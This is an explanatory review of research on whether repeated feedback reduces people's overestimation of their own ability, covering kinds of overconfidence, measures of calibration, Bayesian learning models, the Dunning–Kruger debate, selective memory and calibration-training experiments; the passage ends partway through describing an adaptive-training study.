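# Does repeated feedback reduce overestimation of one's own ability?

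## What it means to overestimate oneself and how it is measured

Overestimating one's own ability means believing that one has done better, or can do better, than one really has or can. Psychologists measure it by asking people to estimate how well they did, will do or can do. They then compare this self-estimate with a result that others can check, such as an exam mark or the number of right answers on a quiz. Freund and Kasten (2011) point out in *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* that someone who overrates their own intelligence may aim for a career that proves too difficult.

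Feedback alone may not be enough to correct overestimation, because people already get a great deal of it. Freund and Kasten note that everyday life gives people so much information about how well they do that their self-estimates ought to be close to unbiased, yet many studies find them distorted, mostly upwards. Foster, Was and colleagues (2017) found that students were still overconfident even after thirteen class exams. People may ignore what they learn, or a past result may be a weaker guide to the next one than it seems. In the second case, some error would remain however well people listened.

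### Three kinds of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" covers several different mistakes, three of which Moore and Healy (2008) separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student who got three questions right out of ten thinks he got five. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks hers was the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being more certain of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. For example, when researchers ask people for ranges that are 90% sure to contain the answers to questions such as the length of the Nile, the ranges are too narrow and contain the right answer less than half the time.

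A person can make one of these mistakes without the others. For example, someone may underestimate her own score but still show overprecision by being far too sure of her estimate.

One very common method does not separate overestimation from overprecision. In about three quarters of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy found, researchers asked people how confident they were in each answer. For example, they might ask whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely the answer is to be right, from 50% to 100%. People who are too sure of their answers overrate both their performance and the precision of their knowledge. Much of the laboratory work on training people's confidence uses questions of this form, so it is less direct evidence about overestimation than it may appear.

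### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Across tasks, overestimating one's score and overplacing oneself relative to others tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others; on easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others. This explanation does not appeal to vanity.

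The model runs as follows. A quiz-taker's score is S + L, where S is the average score on the quiz and L is her own departure from that average. Beforehand she expects S to be about m, and L to be zero. Once she has finished, but before anyone marks the quiz, she has only a gut feeling about her score, which equals the true score plus a random error E. Let vS, vL and vE be the variances of S, L and E, that is, how widely she thinks each could vary. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence, then gives her best estimate of her own score:

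estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × gut feeling, where w = vE / (vS + vL + vE)

(The published article has vL + vE on top of the fraction. That is the right weight for estimating the quiz average S. Applied to her own score, it would leave her wrong even when her gut feeling was perfect, which the article's own text rules out.)

Suppose she expected a score of 5 out of 10, and the variances are 6 for S, 2 for L and 2 for E. The quiz turns out to be hard, everyone including her scores 1, and her gut feeling is accurate. The weight w on her prior expectation is 0.2, so she estimates her own score at 1.8. For other people that weight is 0.4, so she estimates their scores at 2.6. She has overestimated herself by 0.8 and wrongly placed herself 0.8 below the rest. If everyone scores 9 instead, she guesses 8.2 for herself and 7.4 for others, so she underestimates herself by 0.8 and wrongly places herself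 0.8 above the rest.

Moore and Healy had 82 participants each take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned money for good scores and for accurate estimates.

| Quizzes | Average score | Average self-estimate | Overestimation | Overplacement |
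|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

This pattern matches what the model implies. Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty, and the model does little to explain why. Participants were about 90% confident in the ranges they gave, but the true score fell inside them 73% of the time.

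Participants in this experiment also received repeated feedback. After every quiz they marked their own answers, then saw their score, the other person's score and their own percentile rank. On the hard quizzes the average overestimate was 1.15 questions in the first three rounds, 0.69 in the next three and 0.63 in the last three. Most of the drop came after the first three rounds, and Moore and Healy found no significant linear trend. They had expected this, since people who already combine their information sensibly have little room to improve. However, this was a rather harsh test of learning, because topics and difficulty changed from round to round in random order, which made one quiz's score a poor guide to the next.

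Test difficulty complicates any study of feedback. If people practise between two tests, the second test becomes easier for them, and their overestimation may shrink for that reason alone.

Overconfidence also varies among people doing the same task. Among people taking the same quiz, those who overestimated more also tended to overplace more (a correlation of .29), even though the correlation across the 18 quizzes was −.64. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, report that all three kinds share a common core that is stable within a person over short and long periods, although correlations between single measures tend to be modest. Some people can be consistently more overconfident than others even if a hard quiz pushes everyone's estimates up relative to their scores.

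### Measuring the error

Suppose a student takes three tests of 20 questions each. She labels each answer "sure" or "unsure", and the number she labels "sure" is her self-estimate.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-estimate | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14.3 |
| Actual score | 12 | 15 | 16 | 14.3 |
| Signed bias | +3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Absolute error | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Right answers she was sure of | 12 of 12 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 16 | |
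| Wrong answers she was sure of | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | |
| Resolution (first share minus second) | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Signed bias is the self-estimate minus the actual result, so a positive number means overestimation. The test-taker's signed bias averages zero because her overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Absolute error ignores the direction of each error, and hers averages two questions, since she was wrong on every test. Resolution is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from the wrong ones. She overestimated her score most on Test 1, but her confidence was also most informative there, since every answer she doubted was wrong. On Test 2 she estimated her total almost correctly, but the answers she felt sure of were not much more likely to be right than the others.

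Calibration, in the broad sense, is agreement between people's self-estimates or stated confidence and their actual results. "Better calibrated" can mean several things, because people can improve on one measure of calibration while getting worse on another. If a teacher persuaded this student to lower every estimate by one question, her overestimate on Test 1 would fall from 3 to 2, but her average absolute error would rise from 2 to 2.3, and she would underestimate herself on average. Researchers who looked only for lower self-estimates would count this as a success.

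Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel out when averaged across people. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 45 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question test of logical reasoning. On average, the students thought they had answered 13.3 questions correctly and had actually answered 12.9, a negligible difference. But the lowest-scoring quarter estimated 14.2 and got 9.6, while the highest-scoring quarter estimated 14.0 and got 16.9.

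When people state probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score, the average of (f − d)², where f is the stated probability and d is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A doctor who gives pneumonia an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the patient has it and 0.64 if not. The score combines calibration (how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies) with resolution (how well they distinguish cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't). Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, use an example from Liberman and Tversky to show that forecasts can be well calibrated but have poor resolution. A doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy is almost perfectly calibrated, since about half of them are, but the forecasts don't help tell boys from girls.

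Resolution is harder to measure than the student's table suggests. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that simple correlations between confidence and accuracy also reflect a person's willingness to sound confident. Someone too shy to label any answer "sure" would appear to have no self-knowledge. Resolution also tends to rise as the task gets easier, so a person who has only improved at the task can look like a better judge of their own answers. Fleming and Lau recommend measures that compare a person's resolution with the best that someone at the same level of performance could achieve.

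### When people estimate, and what they learn afterwards

A prediction is a self-estimate made before a test, and a postdiction is one made after the test but before the result is known. Postdictions are usually more accurate. In *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing* (2025), participants who took an ordinary multiple-choice test overestimated themselves beforehand, but their estimates afterwards were more accurate or even too low, probably because they could remember how answering the questions had gone. They had received no feedback, so an improvement from prediction to postdiction is not evidence that feedback works. To test whether it does, researchers need to compare predictions with later predictions, or postdictions with later postdictions.

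Outcome feedback is the result, such as a grade or the correct answer. Calibration feedback shows how far a person's self-estimates or confidence were from the results. For the student's first test, the outcome feedback is "12 out of 20", and the calibration feedback is "you expected 15 and got 12, and three of the answers you were sure of were wrong". She could work out the calibration feedback herself, but only if she remembered her estimates and compared them with the results. Most grades, sales figures and match results come as outcome feedback alone.

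The type of feedback seems to matter. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) found that calibration feedback improved forecasters' calibration, while simple outcome feedback did very little. Stone and Opel distinguished another type, environmental feedback, which is information about the task, such as the fact that high fever often accompanies pneumonia, given to a doctor. It can improve people's performance without showing them anything about their own errors.

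### How accurate self-estimates usually are

The best summary figure comes from Freund and Kasten, who pooled 154 correlations from 41 studies between people's estimates of their own cognitive ability and their scores on standardised tests. The average correlation was .33, where 0 would mean that self-estimates were unrelated to test scores and 1 that they ranked people exactly as the tests did. Someone who used self-estimates to predict IQ scores would typically be off by about 14 points, barely better than the 15 points they would be off by if they guessed the average for everyone.

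People judged their numerical ability noticeably more accurately than their general intelligence. Freund and Kasten suggest that school mathematics may be the reason, since its answers are usually clearly right or wrong and pupils soon find out how good they are. That would suggest feedback helps, but they proposed this explanation after the fact, and the studies did not vary how much feedback people had received. Taking the test before estimating one's ability did not significantly raise the correlation between estimates and test scores.

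A correlation also doesn't measure whether people's estimates are too high on average. If everyone added ten points to an accurate self-estimate, the correlation would still be perfect. *Unskilled and unaware*, a 2024 study of 653 people sitting an exam, found a correlation of .49 between estimated and actual scores, well above the figure for intelligence. But the average estimate was 78.5, while the average score was 67.8.

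Overestimation is usually greatest among the people who score lowest, a pattern now known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Across their tests of humour, grammar and logic, Kruger and Dunning found that the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile, meaning they outscored only about 12% of their peers, but placed themselves at the 62nd. The top quarter underestimated themselves; on the grammar test, for example, they scored at the 89th percentile but put their performance at the 70th. Researchers still dispute how much of this pattern is a statistical artefact.

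Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people often need the same knowledge to recognise a right answer as to give one. If so, poor performers may gain little from just seeing better work. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning brought back the top and bottom quarters and asked each person to grade five of their peers' tests. The bottom quarter graded less accurately than the top quarter. After grading, the top quarter raised their estimates of how they ranked among their peers, which made those estimates more accurate. The bottom quarter did not lower theirs, even though the tests they had graded were on average better than their own.

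## What theory predicts when feedback is repeated

People who grade others' tests get only indirect evidence about their own ability. A series of their own test results is much better evidence, and Bayes's rule gives the rate at which their overestimation should shrink as those results come in.

### A benchmark for learning from results

Suppose a student expects to average 80 in her exams, but her true average is 65. Luck moves each result up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation), and she is equally unsure of her 80. Her expectation then deserves the same weight as one exam result. After n results that average 65, her best estimate is

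(80 + 65n) / (n + 1)

and she overestimates herself by 15 / (n + 1). The error is 15 points before any exam, 7.5 after one result, 5 after two and about 1.2 after twelve. Most of the correction comes early. A study that follows people through their first few results should find a large drop, while one that starts after their tenth should find hardly any, even if everyone is learning perfectly.

The formula assumes that her true average stays the same, that luck on one exam is unrelated to luck on the next, and that she remembers every result and knows how much luck affects scores. It also describes how estimates change on average, so an individual student might score 78 on her first exam and reasonably keep believing for a while that her average is 80.

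Her overestimation shrinks more slowly if she starts out more sure of her 80. If she is about three times as sure, her expectation counts for as much as ten exam results. She could reasonably be that sure if she had averaged 80 in ten similar exams at her last school. Noisier exams also slow the change. If luck moves results by 20 points instead of 10, her original expectation counts for four exams. If her original expectation counts for k exams, she overestimates herself by 15k / (k + n) points after n results.

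| Results so far | Benchmark (k = 1) | Firm expectation (k = 10) | Noisier exams (k = 4) | True average falls 1 point per exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 8.1 |

In the last column, her true average drops by a point after each exam, perhaps because the course gets harder, but she still treats it as fixed. Her overestimation shrinks at first and then grows again, because her old results reflect a higher average than she has now. If her true average rose by a point per exam instead, she would be underestimating herself by the fifth result.

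A student who knows that her ability changes should give recent results more weight. If her ability changes at random by about 7 points between exams, the best weight for the newest result stays at one half, however many exams she has taken. Her initial overestimation then disappears faster than in the benchmark, but her estimate never becomes precise. It will typically be about 7 points too high or too low, compared with less than 3 points after twelve exams if her ability is fixed.

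Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, call it a long-standing puzzle that overconfidence can persist under repeated feedback, since Bayesian updating should seemingly correct it. The Bayesian benchmark suggests that how puzzling this is depends on how many results people have had and how informative those results were. The students whom Foster, Was and colleagues found still overconfident after thirteen exams may have had firm expectations, or their result on one exam may have been a poor guide to the next. Overestimation that persisted after a hundred informative results would be harder to explain this way.

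### When apparent overconfidence is rational

The student in the benchmark starts with inaccurate beliefs, but *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) argues that even people who start with accurate beliefs and learn correctly from experience can look overconfident as a group. An earlier version, *Overconfidence?* (2007), illustrates this with drivers.

A third of the drivers are low-skilled and have an 80% chance of an accident in any period. Another third are medium-skilled, with a 40% chance, and the rest are highly skilled and never have accidents. Nobody knows their own type, so at first everyone rates themselves as average. After one period, 60% of drivers have had no accident. Each of them should conclude that they have a 5/9 chance of being highly skilled, a 3/9 chance of being medium-skilled and a 1/9 chance of being low-skilled. Their expected accident rate is therefore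 22%, against 40% for drivers in general. So 60% of drivers rate themselves better than average without making any error in reasoning. The other 40% know that they are not highly skilled and think they are probably low-skilled. Averaged over all drivers, these beliefs match the true proportions exactly.

More experience removes the effect in this example. After a second period, only 47% of drivers still have a clean record, and eventually only the skilled third do. More generally, Benoît and Dubra prove that if everyone knows their own skill for certain, no more than half can place themselves above the median. While people are still unsure of their skill, almost any share of them can rationally do so. A survey in which most new drivers claim to be better than average is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. The same answers would be stronger evidence if they came from people with long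 and informative records.

This argument is about overplacement. It doesn't excuse a general tendency to overestimate one's score, because the overestimates and underestimates of a large population with accurate starting beliefs should cancel out. (An unexpectedly hard test is an exception, as Moore and Healy's model shows, since it surprises everyone in the same direction.)

Even for rankings, there are limits to what rational people can claim. If people rank themselves by the midpoint of their beliefs, at most 40% can rationally place themselves in the top fifth. In a 1981 survey by Ola Svenson, 46% of American students placed their driving skill there, which is 6 percentage points above that limit and 26 above the share who can actually be in the top fifth. Swedish students' answers in the same survey about how safely they drove were within the limits.

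*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) uses a stricter test. In one experiment, 129 people saw a sample of an easy quiz and then chose between bets. One choice was between winning $10 if they scored in the top 30% and a 50% chance of winning $10 by drawing a poker chip. Betting on yourself makes sense only if you have at least a 50% chance of reaching the top 30%. Since people's chances must average 30%, some people must be wrong if more than 60% prefer to bet on themselves. Across two experiments, Benoît and colleagues found more overplacement than their rational model allows, though not in every test. They list four other teams that ran sound tests, of which two found overplacement and two, including Moore and Healy, did not. So some overplacement seems to be real, at least on easy quizzes, but counting the people who call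 themselves better than average is a poor way to measure it.

### How improvement can appear without learning

Statistics can also create the appearance that feedback has worked. Suppose a class averages 70 on a test with a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences between students and the rest is luck. Students who score 50 were probably unlucky as well as weak. Their expected true level is

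70 + 0.6 × (50 − 70) = 58

Suppose these students know their true level and give it as their self-estimate before both this test and the next. On the first test they estimate 58 on average and score 50, so they look overconfident by 8 points. On the second test their luck is average, so they score about 58 and look accurate. A teacher who told them their marks between the tests might conclude that feedback had corrected their overconfidence, even though it had taught them nothing about their ability. Students who scored 90 on the first test would instead look 8 points underconfident at first and accurate later.

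This is regression to the mean. An extreme score tends to precede a less extreme one because part of any score is chance. It also affects studies that pick out the people who overestimated themselves most, since many of them just had a bad day. The problem disappears if researchers average over the whole class, unless the students who did badly drop out before the second test. Researchers can also give both tests to a comparison group without feedback, which will show the same false improvement, and subtract it.

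It also helps to look at self-estimates and scores separately. In this example, the estimates stayed at 58 and only the scores changed. If feedback had corrected an overestimate, the estimates would have come down.

### Do low performers have worse insight?

Regression to the mean is also central to the dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect. Kruger and Dunning attributed low scorers' overconfidence to poor insight into their own ability, but the psychologists Krueger and Mueller replied in 2002 that everyone might be equally bad at judging themselves. If test scores are partly luck and most people think they are above average, the lowest scorers will still look the most overconfident.

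In *Why the unskilled are unaware*, Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) tried to measure how much of the pattern came from luck. They asked 124 students to estimate their scores straight after a psychology exam marked out of 40. The bottom quarter estimated 30.4 on average but had scored 22.2, while the top quarter estimated 32.9 and had scored 34.8. The researchers estimated the exam's reliability from the .50 correlation between its scores and those on a second exam five weeks later. Correcting for the exam's imperfect reliability reduced their estimate of the bottom quarter's overestimation from 8.4 points to 7.2, and of the top quarter's underestimation from 1.7 points to 0.2.

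Much the same pattern appeared at a debating tournament where teams heard no results until they had finished six rounds. The bottom quarter of debaters thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The judges' scores were fairly reliable (.85), so correcting for measurement error made little difference. In further experiments, low performers still overestimated themselves when given incentives to be accurate, which suggests that they were not just pretending to be confident.

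Ehrlinger and colleagues also answered a critique by Burson, Larrick and Klayman, who argued that low performers appear to judge their rank least accurately only on tasks that seem easy. On hard tasks, they argued, everyone thinks they did worse than others, so top performers misjudge their rank the most. But the psychology exam was fairly hard. The average mark was 71%, and the bottom quarter averaged about 55%, a failing mark. Those students still overestimated both their rank and their score.

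Replication Index's blog post *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* objects to correcting for reliability because students are trying to estimate the score they actually got, whatever part luck played. The more basic problem is that self-estimates and scores correlate imperfectly. The post describes a simulation in which Ackerman, Beier and Bowen drew 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of .19 and treated them as scores and self-estimates. The lowest quarter's scores averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean, but their self-estimates averaged only 0.21 below it. The usual pattern appeared even though no one in the simulation had worse insight than anyone else.

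In a reply quoted in the post, Dunning said that calling the pattern regression only relabels it, and that someone still has to explain why self-estimates are only loosely related to performance. That is a fair point, but it concerns everyone's insight, and the pattern alone cannot show that low performers have less insight than other people.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, devised a test for such a difference. In their model, a person starts with an expectation about their own ability, judges whether each of their answers was right, and combines the two using Bayes's rule. They misjudge each answer with some probability, where 0 is perfect insight and 0.5 is guessing. Even with perfect insight, low scorers overestimate themselves somewhat, because their expectation pulls their estimate up. A more optimistic expectation raises everyone's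 estimates. Misjudging answers more often makes the estimates of good and bad performers more alike.

Jansen and colleagues compared a version in which everyone has the same error rate with one in which the error rate falls as a person's score rises. The two differ most at very high and very low scores, and averaging results within each quarter of a class hides the difference. So they repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's studies online, with over 3,500 people in each. Participants answered 20 questions on grammar or logic and then estimated how many they had got right.

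| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average self-estimate | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Best-fitting error rate, if the same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best-fitting error rate, if it depends on score: from no right answers to full marks | 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.35 |

The version of the model in which low performers have worse insight fitted both sets of data better, with strong statistical evidence. However, the difference in insight looks modest. Even the best performers seemed to misjudge about a third of their answers, and letting the error rate vary reduced the total squared error of the model's predictions by only 1% to 2%. Much of that error is variation between people with the same score, which neither version is meant to explain. The data also don't show whether low performers misjudge individual answers more often or just give less weight to how the test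 went. The argument has continued since, and *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) is subtitled an "empirical refutation" of Kruger and Dunning's account.

Poor insight could explain why low performers overestimate themselves at first, but it explains less well why they would continue to after repeated feedback. A student who can't tell which of her answers are wrong can still read her mark, and if she remembers her last ten marks she can predict the next one reasonably well. For her overestimation to last, something must also interfere with learning from the marks.

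### Selective memory

People may remember good results better than bad ones. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, suggest why people might want to. Thinking well of oneself is pleasant, and believing in one's own ability makes it easier to convince others. But the paper mainly emphasizes motivation. People often give up on things they had wanted to finish, and confidence makes them more likely to persist. Someone who expects to be tempted to quit therefore has a reason to keep bad news out of mind, for example by dwelling on praise or looking for faults in a critic. However, they may then attempt things that are not worth attempting.

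In the model, people who receive bad news about their ability can make themselves less likely to remember it later, but they can't invent good news. They later know they have this tendency, so if they recall no bad news, they allow for the possibility that they have forgotten it.

Suppose 30% of people have an ability of 80 and the rest have an ability of 50. Only the less able receive bad news, and they forget it 80% of the time, so 86% of people remember no bad news. If these people understand how their memory works, they realise that only 30 in every 86 of them have an ability of 80, so they estimate their own ability at about 60.5. As a result, 56% of people overestimate themselves by about 10.5 points, and 14% are accurate. The other 30%, who are the able people, underestimate themselves by about 19.5 points because they cannot tell whether they received no bad news or forgot it. The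 average error is zero, even though most people are overconfident.

In this model, people therefore overestimate themselves on average only if they are somewhat naive. If they were completely naive and took their memories at face value, the 56% would overestimate themselves by 30 points and nobody would underestimate themselves. Bénabou and Tirole find complete naivety implausible, since a person who keeps suppressing bad news will probably notice the habit, but they accept that people may be only partly aware of it.

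Their model covers a single piece of news. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, worked out what happens when results keep coming and people don't realise that their memory is selective. In one example, a person passes half of the tests they take. They remember every pass but recall each failure with a probability of only 0.8. In the long run they believe that their chance of passing is

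0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 5/9, or about 56%

Further tests make this belief steadier but no more accurate. Forgetting alone does not cause a lasting error, because a person who forgot passes and failures equally often would still end up with an accurate estimate of their ability.

Selective memory may leave only a fairly small lasting error. Suppose half of the benchmark student's results are 75 and half are 55, and she forgets half of the bad ones. The results she remembers average 68.3, so her self-estimate falls from 80 towards 68.3 and stays about 3 points above her actual average of 65. The time since the last result may also matter. If she remembers a bad result when it is fresh and forgets it later, her self-estimate will drop and then drift back up. Researchers have tested this possibility by questioning people again a month after feedback.

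Koszegi, Loewenstein and Murooka, in *Fragile Self-Esteem*, add that what people remember may depend on how they currently feel about themselves. Someone who feels confident recalls more successes, which keeps them confident, and someone who feels low recalls more failures. A person could then hold either a high or a low opinion of themselves on the same record, and might swing between the two without any new evidence.

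### Underrating results and ruling out low ability

People might also remember all their results but treat them as less informative than they are, which Huffman and colleagues mention as a possible reason for slow learning. If the benchmark student thinks her exams are mostly luck, she will give her original 80 too much weight, and her self-estimate will still come down, but slowly. It should respond just as slowly to good news. Her self-estimate could follow the same path as that of someone with good reason for a firm expectation. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know what she believes about the exams, or what evidence she had before taking them.

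Some people may never have considered the possibility that they are bad at something. Bayes's rule multiplies the starting probability of each possible level of ability by how well that level explains the results, so a level that starts at zero stays at zero. If the student is certain that her true average is at least 75, her estimate can fall no lower than 75. She will have to explain the remaining 10 points some other way, such as harsh marking, and every new exam will make her surer that the marking is harsh.

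Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, show that a person with fixed overconfidence can draw the wrong conclusions about the outside world from feedback, act on them, and perform worse as a result. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which two equally able coworkers share a project equally, and it succeeds half the time. One of them believes their own ability is 5/9 when it is really 1/2, so to explain the results they must conclude that their coworker's ability is only 4/9. If they then take on three quarters of the work and the success rate stays at a half, they must lower their estimate of their coworker's ability to 1/3, which gives them a reason to delegate even less.

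Applied to the same student, these theories lead to different amounts of overestimation as results accumulate:

| Results so far | Benchmark | Treats each result as worth a tenth of its real value | Forgets half of her bad results | Rules out anything below 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 10.7 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 10 |

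(The last column takes the level she considers most likely as her self-estimate.)

The student who gives her exam results too little weight is further from the truth than the one with selective memory after twelve results, but closer after a hundred. Researchers who study only one course could easily mistake slow learning for a permanent error, or the reverse.

Changing the feedback may distinguish between the theories better than waiting. Showing the student her full record just before she makes an estimate should help if she has been forgetting bad results, but not if she has ruled out low ability. If she underrates how much exams reveal about her ability, showing her how well earlier results predicted later ones might help more. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest delivering bad news with praise for something unrelated. If that makes the bad news less unpleasant to remember, it should reduce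 overestimation caused by selective memory but do nothing for someone with a fixed belief in their own ability. Researchers can also ask people what they remember and compare the answers with the records, as Huffman and colleagues did with store managers.

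## Laboratory training with scored confidence judgements

Calibration training makes people record how sure they are of their answers, which they seldom do otherwise, so that they can compare their confidence with their results. Participants answer a long series of two-choice questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, and state the probability that each answer is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. The experimenter then groups the answers by stated probability and shows the participant what share of each group was right.

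Suppose one participant's first 200 answers look like this:

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 60% | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 80% | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 90% | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| 100% | 40 | 34 | 85% |

Her stated probabilities average 75%, but she got 66.5% right, so she was overconfident by 8.5 percentage points. In effect, she expected 150 right answers and got 133. She could use the table to correct for this by saying 85% when she feels certain, 73% when she feels 90% sure, and so on. That would remove her overconfidence, but she would know no more about cities and be no better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones.

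Luck typically moves the share of right answers by only about 3 points over 200 questions, so she can't easily blame an error of 8.5 points on bad luck. If people learn the way the Bayesian benchmark assumes, one session should remove most of the error.

### How quickly people learn

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After every session, participants saw their calibration graph and scores and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

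The two experiments trained only 24 people. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence: Feedback and Item Difficulty Effects*, criticize them for relying on a dozen acquaintances of the experimenters, and note that people who were well calibrated at the start did not improve. They also doubt that we can learn much from such statistical feedback about everyday life, where nobody receives it.

Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) had less success. Over four weeks, they gave some participants detailed statistics on their performance on a similar test a week earlier, and gave others no feedback. According to Pulford and Colman, the feedback did not significantly improve calibration or reduce overconfidence. It did seem to improve resolution, but Stone and Opel suspect that this was an artefact. Participants had to think of the answers themselves, and the researchers dropped the questions left blank,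 more than a third of the total, which left few judgements per person. The feedback may have led people to use a wider variety of probabilities, which raises measured resolution even if nobody gains insight. With so few judgements, the experiment may also have missed a real gain in calibration.

Benson and Önkal found that calibration feedback worked and outcome feedback did very little. Their participants made 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. The improvement again came in a single step, but this time between the second and third sessions, after two rounds of feedback. This may be because 55 forecasts are much noisier evidence than 200 answers.

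### Feedback on confidence compared with teaching the subject

Stone and Opel tested whether learning about one's own errors and learning about the subject have different effects. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who had never studied art history. For each slide, the students saw two periods, such as medieval and Renaissance, and stated the probability that the work came from the later one. Half of the slides were easy and half were hard.

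The researchers then randomly divided the students into three groups for 45 minutes. The first group received calibration feedback. Each of these students saw a graph of their own judgements and spent two to five minutes with an experimenter, who advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. The second group heard a 30-minute lecture on how to recognise the four periods and practised on 20 slides. The third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

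| | Share right (%) | Average confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: calibration feedback | 56 → 58 | 75 → 69 | 18.8 → 10.6 |
| Hard slides: lecture | 57 → 71 | 75 → 90 | 17.6 → 18.4 |
| Hard slides: neither | 58 → 60 | 77 → 77 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Easy slides: calibration feedback | 73 → 75 | 77 → 72 | 4.2 → −2.2 |
| Easy slides: lecture | 74 → 81 | 78 → 92 | 4.1 → 11.2 |
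| Easy slides: neither | 75 → 79 | 80 → 82 | 4.9 → 2.3 |

Calibration feedback lowered confidence and left accuracy almost unchanged. On the hard slides, it reduced overconfidence by about 6 points more than the unrelated task did, a difference of borderline statistical significance. On the easy slides, the difference was about 4 points and could well have been due to chance. The feedback did not improve resolution.

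The students who received the feedback followed the experimenter's advice, with their graphs and notes in front of them. They mostly stopped using 0% and 100%, and most of their judgements fell between 30% and 70%. Their confidence fell by 6 points on the hard slides and 4 points on the easy ones, although they had been far more overconfident on the hard ones. They seem to have learned to sound less sure in general, which left them slightly underconfident on the easy slides.

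The lecture raised students' share of right answers on the hard slides by 14 points and made them better at telling the periods apart. But their confidence rose by 15 points, so they remained as overconfident as before. On the easy slides, confidence rose twice as much as accuracy. Stone and Opel think the students were being reasonable, because they knew they had learned something, the lecturer had presented the signs of each period as fairly definite rules, and nobody had told them how much they had improved.

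Teaching does not always raise overconfidence. In an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people who studied samples of European and American handwriting became more accurate and less overconfident. The participants had to work out any rules themselves, so they may have expected less of their training.

Telling people which answers are right can reduce overconfidence or increase it. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which participants answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then learned the correct answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't remained overconfident. In another study, by Stankov and Crawford, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, perhaps because they felt they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that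 feedback reduces overconfidence only to the extent that it gives people an accurate idea of how they are doing.

Pulford and Colman tested ordinary feedback, in which people learn after each question whether they were right. They read 20 trivia questions to each of 150 students, who wrote down an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Each student received only hard, only medium or only easy questions. Those with hard questions were overconfident by 7.5 points on average, while those with medium and easy questions were underconfident by 9.5 and 11.4 points. Hearing the correct answers made no significant difference. On the hard questions, calibration improved towards the end of the quiz with or without feedback. However, 20 questions are not much to learn from, since luck alone would typically move a student's share of right answers by about 10 points.

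### Training people to judge what they see

In most of these experiments, people could get better at the task while they learned to judge their own performance. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* by having a computer adjust the difficulty so that everyone got about 75% of answers right. They also criticise earlier training studies for not giving the comparison group equally engaging feedback on something else.

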